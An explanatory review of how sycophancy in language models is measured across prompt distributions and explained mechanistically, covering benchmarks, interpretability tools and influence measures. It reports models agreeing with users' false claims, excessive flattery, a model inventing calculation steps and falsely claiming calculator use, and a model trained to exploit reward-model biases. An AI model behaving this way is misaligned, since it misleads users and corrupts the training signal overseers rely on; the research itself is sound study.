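# Interpreting Dispositions Such as Sycophancy Across Inputs

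## What is a disposition, and how does explaining one differ from explaining an output?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it between the input and the answer. Most detailed results in the field concern single answers. A researcher picks one prompt, records the model's internal numbers and works out which of them produced the next word. People who use or regulate models often want to understand a disposition, or trait, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of inputs. One example is sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with a user or flattery of them. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) defines it as a "tendency to defer, flatter, or agree with a user" even against the truth, and calls for a framework that explains its structure across contexts. Researchers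 disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy, and different benchmarks count different ones.

One answer that looks sycophantic does not show that the model is sycophantic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, a problem that required the cosine of 23423. They also told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute that cosine, at least not directly, but it wrote out a calculation anyway. The researchers traced its internal steps and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. The last step of the problem was to multiply by 5, so the model reported a cosine of 0.8, which gives 4. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic describes this as "a plausible-sounding argument designed to agree with the user".

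Ignorance could explain much of it, though. A model that can't work out an answer has some reason to use the user's. The invented working is a fault, but perhaps a different one from deference, because when the same model was given the same cosine with no hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and apparently guessed. To rule out ignorance, a researcher has to test whether the model answers correctly before any user states an opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only those multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the options change places. It then counts the share of these for which at least one stated wrong opinion flips the answer. These flips are sycophantic agreement, which means endorsing a user's false claim when the model gives the right answer without that claim. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,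 a small open model, the share was 32.8% in the basic single-round test. This count is generous, since trying more wrong opinions per question will flip more questions.

A model's agreement may also depend on the topic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with both sides of a question, 20 times each. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with one side in every trial and with the other in none. On vegetarianism, the rates were 85% and 0%, so the model seems to favor one side of that question whichever side it is given. A reader who saw only one of its agreeing replies on vegetarianism could easily mistake it for sycophancy.

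### From one answer to a score

Measuring a disposition therefore takes many inputs and a rule for counting. A behaviour evaluation supplies both. The evaluator chooses a prompt distribution, *D*, which is the set of inputs over which the disposition is to hold, with a weight for each kind of input. The evaluator also chooses a judge, *J*, which scores how strongly one response shows the trait. The judge may be a fixed rule or a person, and often it is another language model with a written rubric. The trait score, *T*, is the average:

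$$T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \text{model}(x)}\,[\,J(x, y)\,]$$

*T* is the average score the judge gives over many draws, where each draw pairs a prompt *x* from *D* with a response *y* from the model. If the judge gives 1 when the model caves to a mistaken user and 0 when it does not, *T* is the rate of caving. The prompt is chosen at random, and the response is also random because the model's sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt.

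One argument for such evaluations is that a public score can change developers' incentives. Models become more capable whether or not outsiders measure it, because developers have strong reasons to improve them. Whether sycophancy rises or falls is much less certain, because developers' incentives conflict. Developers also have less reason to build these tests themselves than to build tests of ability, especially when a test might show that a product promotes engagement at the expense of users' well-being.

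*Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from the research group Transluce, describes the behaviour that such a score measures as a proxy for some more general tendency or risk. It recommends choosing situations in two ways, by imitating real use as closely as possible and by varying the conditions widely, because a single scenario can hide a pattern specific to one model.

Philosophers have defined dispositions in a similar way. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that meet those conditions. This definition allows for degrees, and *T* has the same form. It is an alternative to the simplest account, which holds that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, the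 simplest account fails for a glass in protective packing, which would survive the blow yet seems as fragile as before. The standard objection to Manley and Wasserman's definition also applies to *T*: the possible cases are endless, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. An evaluator avoids this problem by fixing *D*, so a trait score means little to anyone who does not know which *D* was used.

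### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models both have a trait score of 0.3 because each caves to a mistaken user on 30% of the prompts in a test set. Model A caves with probability 0.3 on every prompt. Model B always caves on health questions, which make up 30% of the set, and never on anything else.

The difference appears once the evaluator splits the set into kinds of question. If kind *k* has weight $w_k$ and the model's average score on that kind is $T_k$, then

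$$T = \sum_k w_k T_k$$

For Model A, every $T_k$ is 0.3, so the sum is 0.3. For Model B, the sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, which is also 0.3. If the share of health questions doubled to 60%, Model A would stay at 0.3 and Model B would rise to 0.6, although neither model had changed. With no health questions, Model B would appear never to give in. Asking each question several times would also distinguish the models. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both, but all of Model A's variance is between repeated answers to the same prompt, while all of Model B's is between prompts.

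These dispositions call for different explanations. A researcher studying Model A would look for something that responds to any user's opinion and sometimes changes the answer. For Model B, they would have to find what detects a health question and why deference follows. They might well find a component whose removal brings Model B's score to zero, but that would explain only the average, not why the model doesn't defer on history questions. An explanation of a disposition has to account for the pattern across inputs as well as the average, though how to state that target formally is a further problem. Anyone who collects examples of Model B deferring will collect only health questions, and may mistake whatever they find there for the model's general mechanism of agreement.

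The philosophical literature contains nearly the same pair. Manley and Wasserman imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if someone drops it on one particular corner at just the right angle. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter adds an object with the same chance of breaking in every drop. She recommends pooling all fully specific cases and taking the proportion in which the object breaks, rather than sorting drops into types and considering the chances within each type. She prefers pooling because it is simpler, but allows that sorting would justify its extra complexity if it explained more. For language models it does explain more, since sorting inputs by kind distinguishes Model A from Model B. The trait score pools cases as Vetter prefers, so it summarizes behavior fairly but is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it.

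In measurements, real models behave much like Model B. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sorted 37,657 conversations into nine domains and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users may account for some of that gap. Someone quarrelling with a partner probably presses harder for agreement than someone asking about a pension, and figures from live traffic cannot separate the users' influence from the model's.

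The pattern an evaluator finds also depends on which kinds of input they separate. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested language models as tutors and found that sycophancy rates varied fairly modestly by school subject, from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. Within each subject, however, the sycophancy clustered in a few families of misconception. An evaluator who compared only subjects would have seen a pattern closer to Model A's.

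*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) grouped its test items by how consistently a model answered them when asked repeatedly, regardless of topic. Pooled over ten models, a user's fairly confident opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger on items where a model's answers split almost evenly than on items where they were consistent. The models answered most items consistently, which lowered the overall score. The score therefore understated the effect for a user who brings one hard, ambiguous decision. The paper writes this score as the same kind of weighted sum as above and concludes that a claim about susceptibility needs to include both the effect and the number of items for each group.

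People's behavior similarly varies across situations, in patterns that differ from person to person. One person may be agreeable in a quarrel and disagreeable over a game, while another is the opposite. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* cites research in which these individual patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in each of the five main personality traits, roughly as much as stable differences between people did.

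Some researchers conclude that an average is the wrong thing to measure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call dispositions propensities, object that a single summary score shifts with the benchmark's mix of situations and confuses tendency with ability. They assign each model a hidden position θ on a scale such as risk aversion, and each task an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$ within which a model's position must fall for it to do well:

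$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, *a* sets how sharp the edges of the interval are, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Both too little and too much of the trait lead to failure. The researchers find the θ that best fits a model's record of successes and failures. Values they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, which is an advantage over a score that holds only for one mixture of prompts. They tested colour preference, risk, introversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, so whether sycophancy fits the scheme is still open. Model B would be hard to fit because it defers completely on health and not at all elsewhere. A single θ can describe that pattern only if health questions happen to fall together at one end of the scale.

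### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running activation at each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, so they can carry a user's stated opinion to the position where the model forms its answer. Other layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process information at each token separately.

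An activation is a point in a high-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the model's processing varies. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Researchers are interested in directions because single neurons and attention heads are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that each one tends to respond to several unrelated things.

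A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the user has just said something false. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and cannot by themselves identify causes.

Finding causes requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes or neutralises an internal component to see what changes, and patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Lindsey and colleagues did both kinds of experiment on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with Austin. They intervened on features, which are learned components that often respond to a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals.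 When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, which they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. They suppressed each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than removing it.

### Three questions about one behaviour

People often conflate three questions about a sycophantic reply. Why did the model give this output? Why does it tend to give similar outputs? How did training produce that tendency?

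Most circuit studies, which trace the path from input to output through a model's components, explain particular outputs. Earlier methods did too. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes attributional techniques that use gradients to trace a prediction back to parts of the input. The attribution graphs introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also recover the steps in between, but each graph covers one target token on one prompt. To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, add correction terms for that prompt, and freeze the attention patterns the model produced on that prompt. The graph can then show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it.

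That omission matters a great deal for sycophancy. In the cosine case, the graph shows how the user's 4 became 0.8 but not why the model attended to the 4, which is where one would expect a disposition to defer to have its effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the gap and conjecture that features related to sycophancy might fill it. They did test their account on variants of the prompt. The model's reasoning on the cosine arrived at whatever answer the user suggested, but on a square root that it could compute, the model kept to the right answer. The account therefore predicts behavior beyond a single input, though only over a very narrow family of inputs. The researchers describe their cases as "existence proofs" and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a selected group.

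Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" from the question of how a model solves a general class of problems, and they use the term mechanistic interpretability only for work on the second. They judge understanding by whether knowing the mechanism lets someone predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Explaining a disposition means answering the second, more general question. It also requires studying the model's behaviour before examining its internals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterising the phenomenon. For Model B, that means finding out that the phenomenon is deference on health.

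Pooling several prompts is one way to move from an output towards a tendency. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) holds one fact fixed, varies its phrasing over *m* prompts, and combines a feature's scores Φ(p) with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent ρ determines whether the pooled score favors features that respond consistently across phrasings or features that respond strongly to a few. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest, so that their ordinary averages are equal. The consistent feature's pooled score is 1 at any ρ, while the erratic feature's is 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. This is the same contrast as between Model A and Model B, but inside the network, and reporting the scores for both exponents shows it. However, the prompts all reword a single fact, so they cover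 far less than the range of inputs that defines a trait.

Research on a model with a planted tendency comes closer to explaining a disposition. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. One such bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. The feature is evidence of a tendency because it is present across unrelated inputs and affects what the model writes. The model had also learned to put chocolate in recipes, but there the bias features contributed only weakly, and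 other pathways, active in ordinary recipe contexts, contributed more. An outside observer would describe both behaviours as one disposition, but they relied on partly different mechanisms, which a graph of the poem alone would not have revealed.

In that experiment, the researchers already knew the answer to the question about training because they had planted the tendency themselves. Ordinary sycophancy arises without anyone planning it, so researchers have to look for its origin in the training data and process. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for it in preference data (records of which answers raters preferred), in how developers specify and optimise the judges that guide training, and in the information a model has about the user. Such work could establish that raters' liking for agreement produced the tendency without identifying the mechanism, since the same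 liking might plausibly produce Model A in one training run and Model B in another.

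## How is sycophancy measured across inputs?

A study of the mechanism behind sycophancy usually starts from a benchmark, whose prompts (*D*) and scoring rule (*J*) determine which behaviour the study explains. Some benchmarks count how often a model endorses a false claim or an opinion that the user has stated. Others measure how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects, how much unearned praise it gives, or how far it protects the user's self-image, for instance by never suggesting that they behaved badly.

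*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours each one covered. Open agreement with a user's mistake about a checkable matter appeared in 44 papers, and open agreement with a user's opinion in 30. Only 12 covered explicit praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered the subtler version, in which a model lowers its standards or defers in ways that imply the user is competent. A paper that reports a mechanism for "sycophancy" has therefore most likely studied agreement with factual errors.

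### Agreement with a stated view

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses an early test by Ethan Perez and colleagues. In the test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on philosophy, politics or language processing the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, including those the model would have given without knowing that view. If half the users hold each view, a model that always picks the same option scores 50% without deferring to anyone.

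Paired prompts remove these coincidences. The researcher asks the same question with and without the user's view and compares the answers. If *a* is the answer that the view *v* favours, the effect on question *x* is

$$\Delta(x) = P(a \mid x, v) - P(a \mid x)$$

If a model gives answer *a* 70% of the time when the prompt includes the user's view and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the view has shifted the rate by 10 points. The model's own leaning toward *a* can't explain this difference, because it is present in both cases. The difference doesn't show which part of the added text caused the shift, and mentioning an answer might be enough.

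The control must also closely match the test conversation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* replays a conversation that contains a question, an answer, a line of pushback and a request to answer again. For the control, it deletes only the pushback, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did so up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems. Without the control, all of those changes would have counted as effects of the user's pressure.

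A model may agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the right answer, and pairing prompts doesn't rule this out. Researchers therefore add a knowledge filter, which keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses such a filter to build training data for probes, along with a different kind of pair. The user asserts a true value in one prompt and a false one in the other, and the assistant gives the same fixed reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." A probe can't separate these cases by detecting agreeable language, but it could still do so by detecting that the user's claim is false instead of detecting deference.

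A simple filter also lets through lucky guesses, because a model that guesses at random among four options passes a quarter of the time. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty before the user pushes back, and uses the term "pure sycophancy" only when the model had no uncertainty. It classes the rest as uncertainty-driven conformity and argues that current evaluations mix the two. Complete certainty is hard to establish from samples. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* calculates that a model that gives 21 identical answers could still have up to a 13% chance of giving the other answer. Uncertainty does not explain everything, however. In the three models most affected by a user's opinion, about half of the total effect came from moral questions on which all 21 answers had agreed.

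### Pushback on an answer

The best-known pushback test is *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025). It asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers at four levels of strength, from a bare objection to one with a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. *SycEval* called a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy, and counted both in the overall rate, which was 58.19% across the three models. Gemini had the highest overall rate, 62.47%, but the lowest regressive rate, 9.25%. The other 53.22 points were progressive.

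*FIGS* (2026) objects that this rule gives the same label to yielding without new evidence and to correcting a mistake after a valid challenge. The direction of the change and the model's written work help to separate the two. On the arithmetic problems in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, most kinds of civil pushback prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work. A researcher looking for the internal cause of these changed answers would probably be studying checking in Sonnet and deference in Haiku.

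The wording of the pushback can also change the result. Fanous and colleagues reported that models caved more to objections that came before their answer than to objections that came after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weakest levels of pushback, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five set-ups they tested.

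Even an instruction about answer format affected caving. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer with only a letter from the pushback to the original question, and changed its wording slightly. On the 36 questions that both models answered correctly unaided, caving rose by 19.0 points in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and fell by 7.8 points in another, Qwen3-4B. On all 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, its caving rose by 14.3 points. The knowledge filter therefore changes *D*, and it gives each model a different *D* unless the researcher restricts the comparison to shared questions. The researchers also sampled 20 answers per question, because a model that caves in 20% of samples would show no caving if they took only its most likely answer.

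A user can push back by asserting the opposite answer or by merely questioning the one given. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* ranked ten models by their susceptibility to each kind of pressure and found the two rankings almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion but by only 4.7 under a hedged challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively. Part of the separation comes from the answer format. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on the correction for a drift towards "no".

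### Praise and the user's self-image

A judge that checks only correctness cannot detect flattery, because a model can give the right answer and still praise the user excessively. In cooperative chess games between models, *MT-PingEval* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 models accepted a partner's proposals mainly when the proposals were correct. But some form of the word "apology" appeared in 19.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's longer conversations, and in one example a player apologised for a statement and immediately repeated it. A judge of style would catch this behaviour, which a judge of accuracy would miss.

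Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a term that the sociologist Erving Goffman used for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. Their prompts include 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. A judge, GPT-4o, decides whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing. For each of these behaviours, the score over a prompt set *P* is the model's rate minus the human rate:

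$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right]$$

Here *s* is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 otherwise. Across 11 models, the average gap was 45 percentage points. On the open-ended requests, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people.

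The size of the gap depends on which people the models are compared with. For the posts about wrongdoing, the human replies were the forum's top-voted comments, and someone judging a stranger online may well be blunter than a friend would be. Cheng and colleagues call crowdsourced judgments a pragmatic baseline and leave open how a model should behave.

Their test of moral conflicts needs no such baseline. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the author and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. A model with a consistent moral standard should side with only one party. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. Differences between a model's moral standards and the forum's can't explain these results, because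 the test presents both sides of each conflict.

This does not fully show that the models were deferring to the user, because they might be lenient towards anyone whose side of the story they are given. When the researchers rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict, the rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and went from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. Interpretability researchers who use these pairs could therefore find a mechanism for favouring the person whose side is told and mistake it for one that responds to the user.

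### Why two benchmarks rank Gemini differently

Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. They attribute the reversal to the difference between giving way on facts and affirming people in social situations. That is plausible, but SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. Much of the conflict also comes from SycEval's scoring rule, which counts changes from an incorrect to a correct answer as sycophantic. Such changes make up most of Gemini's score, and without them Gemini would have had the lowest score on SycEval too. Ye and colleagues themselves treat these changes as non-sycophantic in their survey of experts.

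Other comparisons support Cheng and colleagues' broader point that one kind of sycophancy does not reliably predict another. They note that in earlier work Llama-8B had twice the factual sycophancy of Llama-70B, although the two have similar social sycophancy scores. Evidence from inside models also supports this point, since researchers have steered agreement and praise separately.

A judge's scale can change what a study measures even when the prompts stay the same. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a judge rate 8,830 responses from Gemini models for sycophancy from 1 to 5 and also record whether the model had refused or complied. Refusal explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy ratings. Many of the prompts asked for nothing harmful, so the model had nothing to refuse, and a pass mark based on refusal would have been a poor measure of sycophancy.

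### Prompts with a history

Most of these tests start a new conversation for each question, whereas many users have a long history with a model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 US students to use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on the same Reddit forum in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. Some prompts came with no history, some with a student's conversations, and some with a memory profile, which was a summary of the student that a model had written from those conversations.

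| Model | Rate with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest sycophancy rate without context, about 30%. With a memory profile, its rate was roughly 75%, well above GPT 5.1's and somewhat above Claude's. Scores from short, context-free prompts can therefore be misleading about both how models rank and how sycophantic they are. If 80% of conversations included a memory profile, Gemini's expected rate on these requests would be about 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 75% = 66%, more than twice its context-free rate.

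The cause of the increase is less clear. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations from a public dataset also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. The sample was small and included only students, and commercial memory systems may work differently from the study's. Still, a researcher who finds a component that drives agreement on short prompts has no grounds for assuming that it also produces the extra 45 points.

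Short tests also miss repeated pressure. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of real conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. The two groups of conversations probably differed in other ways too.

### Does a test of sycophancy need to ask people?

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that none of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceived the model's behaviour as sycophantic, even though sycophancy is a human-centred idea that involves seeking someone's approval. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" when no one has checked this.

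Most recent research defines sycophancy by the model's outputs and leaves motives out. This works well for sycophantic agreement, which does not depend on anyone's impression of the exchange, but less well for praise or reassurance, which are excessive only by some human standard.

Researchers also check their judges against people. Three annotators labelled 450 examples for ELEPHANT, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on each measure. Jain and colleagues found 81.5% agreement on 300 responses. These checks show that the judge applies a definition much as trained readers would, but not how the reply seemed to the person who asked for advice.

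A stronger argument against relying on users' perceptions is that users judge sycophancy poorly in the cases that matter most. Cheng and colleagues observe that people may mistake an affirming answer for a neutral one. If so, a measure based on perception would miss the most effective flattery. Perception is still worth studying separately, and some researchers have begun to do so. Ye and colleagues cite work by Rehani and others that divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which users dislike to different degrees. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants rated how closely political explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model had accurately inferred those views from earlier conversations.

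Experts also disagree about the boundaries of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average ratings had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while implicit behaviours towards the user as a person, such as a deferential tone, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The objection is therefore strongest for these subtler behaviours. Interpretability researchers can address it by naming the behaviour that the judge scored, since a mechanism for "dropping a known answer after the user objects" is a real finding whether or not people call that behaviour sycophancy.

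### Widening the set of prompts

Writing a broad set of test prompts by hand is slow, so some researchers now have models do it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses a written description of a trait to test for it. One model interprets the description and writes scenarios that might bring the trait out. Another plays the user in each scenario, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For a behaviour called delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reported rates of 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5.

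To test Bloom, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of them. The исключение was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as much. The judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The researchers also ran each scenario five times, which helps distinguish a case like Model A from one like Model B.

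An elicitation rate does not estimate how often the trait appears in ordinary use, because the simulated user tries to draw the behaviour out, adapts to the model's replies and stops when it succeeds. Each model therefore faces a somewhat different *D*. Scores also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 did, a model altered to grow more enthusiastic over the conversation differed from the original by about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. Anthropic advises researchers to report every Bloom score with the configuration file that produced it.

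In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) widened *D* by turning statements from personality questionnaires into situational judgement tests, which are realistic scenarios with one course of action that expresses a trait and one that opposes it. They tested 25 models on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness, and compared the models' advice with the choices of ten people per scenario, drawn from a pool of 550. The tests do not measure sycophancy directly, but they include the human comparison that Batzner and colleagues found missing elsewhere. In social disputes, models often favoured harmony where people preferred to stand their ground. The models' descriptions of themselves also matched their behaviour poorly. For example, they frequently rated themselves low on impulsiveness and then gave impulsive advice.

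## How can an explanation be aimed at an average?

A trait score is an average over prompts, so an explanation of it should identify the parts of the model that raise or lower that average. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) developed a way to do this for image classifiers in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Their method applies to any network with a differentiable output, including a language model.

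The researcher picks a layer and cuts the network there, a cut that Leino and colleagues call a slice. The part below the cut, *h*, turns an input *x* into a list of activations, *z* = *h*(*x*). The part above it, *g*, turns those activations into the quantity of interest, which is the number that the explanation should account for. In an image classifier this might be the score for "cat". The whole computation is then

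$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The researcher also picks a distribution of interest, *P*, which is a set of inputs with a weight for each. The influence of unit *j*, one of the numbers in *z*, is the average over *P* of the derivative of *g* with respect to that unit:

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = h(x)}\right]$$

On each input, the derivative is the rate at which the quantity changes when the researcher nudges the unit. Suppose that *g* = 3*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂. The derivative with respect to *z*₁ is 3 + *z*₂, so it depends on the input. If *z*₂ is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, the derivative is 3 on half and 5 on the rest, and the influence of *z*₁ is the average, 4.

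The choice of *P* determines whether the result explains one output or a tendency. If *P* puts all its weight on a single photograph (a point mass), the average has one term and the influence is the ordinary gradient for that photograph, which bears on why the network called it a cat. If *P* covers all pictures of cats, the influence shows which units the network generally relies on to recognise cats. For a disposition, *P* is the prompt distribution *D* that defines the trait score.

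Leino and colleagues prove that this average of derivatives is the only measure of an input's influence that meets three conditions, and they extend the result to internal units. In a linear model, influence must equal the coefficient. It must depend only on how the network behaves on inputs that *P* covers. And influence over a mixture of distributions must be the weighted average of the influences over each one. For a test set that contains several kinds of question, with weights $w_k$, the last condition gives

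$$\chi_j = \sum_k w_k\, \chi_{j,k}$$

A trait score can be split up in the same way, so a researcher can compare a unit's influence on health questions with the model's deference on them. Some rival methods also require the units' contributions to add up to the total change in the output, but Leino and colleagues reject this condition. The influences they measure therefore don't divide a trait score into shares, and measuring how much of the score a mechanism accounts for takes a separate experiment.

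The quantity can also be a difference between two outputs. Units that respond to wheels raise the scores for both "sports car" and "convertible", so they do little to explain why a network chose one over the other. Leino and colleagues subtracted the "convertible" score from the "sports car" score and measured influence on the difference, which they call a comparative quantity. The most influential unit then responded mainly to the car's hard top.

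### Results in an image classifier and a language model

An average might describe no individual case well. Leino and colleagues tested this on the image classifier VGG16, using five randomly chosen classes of photograph. They switched off the units of one layer in order of influence and tracked how fast the class score fell. They ranked the units separately for each photograph and also by average influence over the class. The score fell almost as fast with the class-average ranking as with the individual ones. The gap was wider when they ranked pixels, as one would expect, since a pelican can appear anywhere in a picture. Internal units are therefore a better place than the input to look for what many cases share.

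They also built what they call experts for each class by keeping the units with the strongest positive and negative influence and setting the rest of the layer to zero. They used the remaining units to decide whether a photograph belonged to the class. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation. The figures are the share of each class's photographs that each version recognised.

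| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

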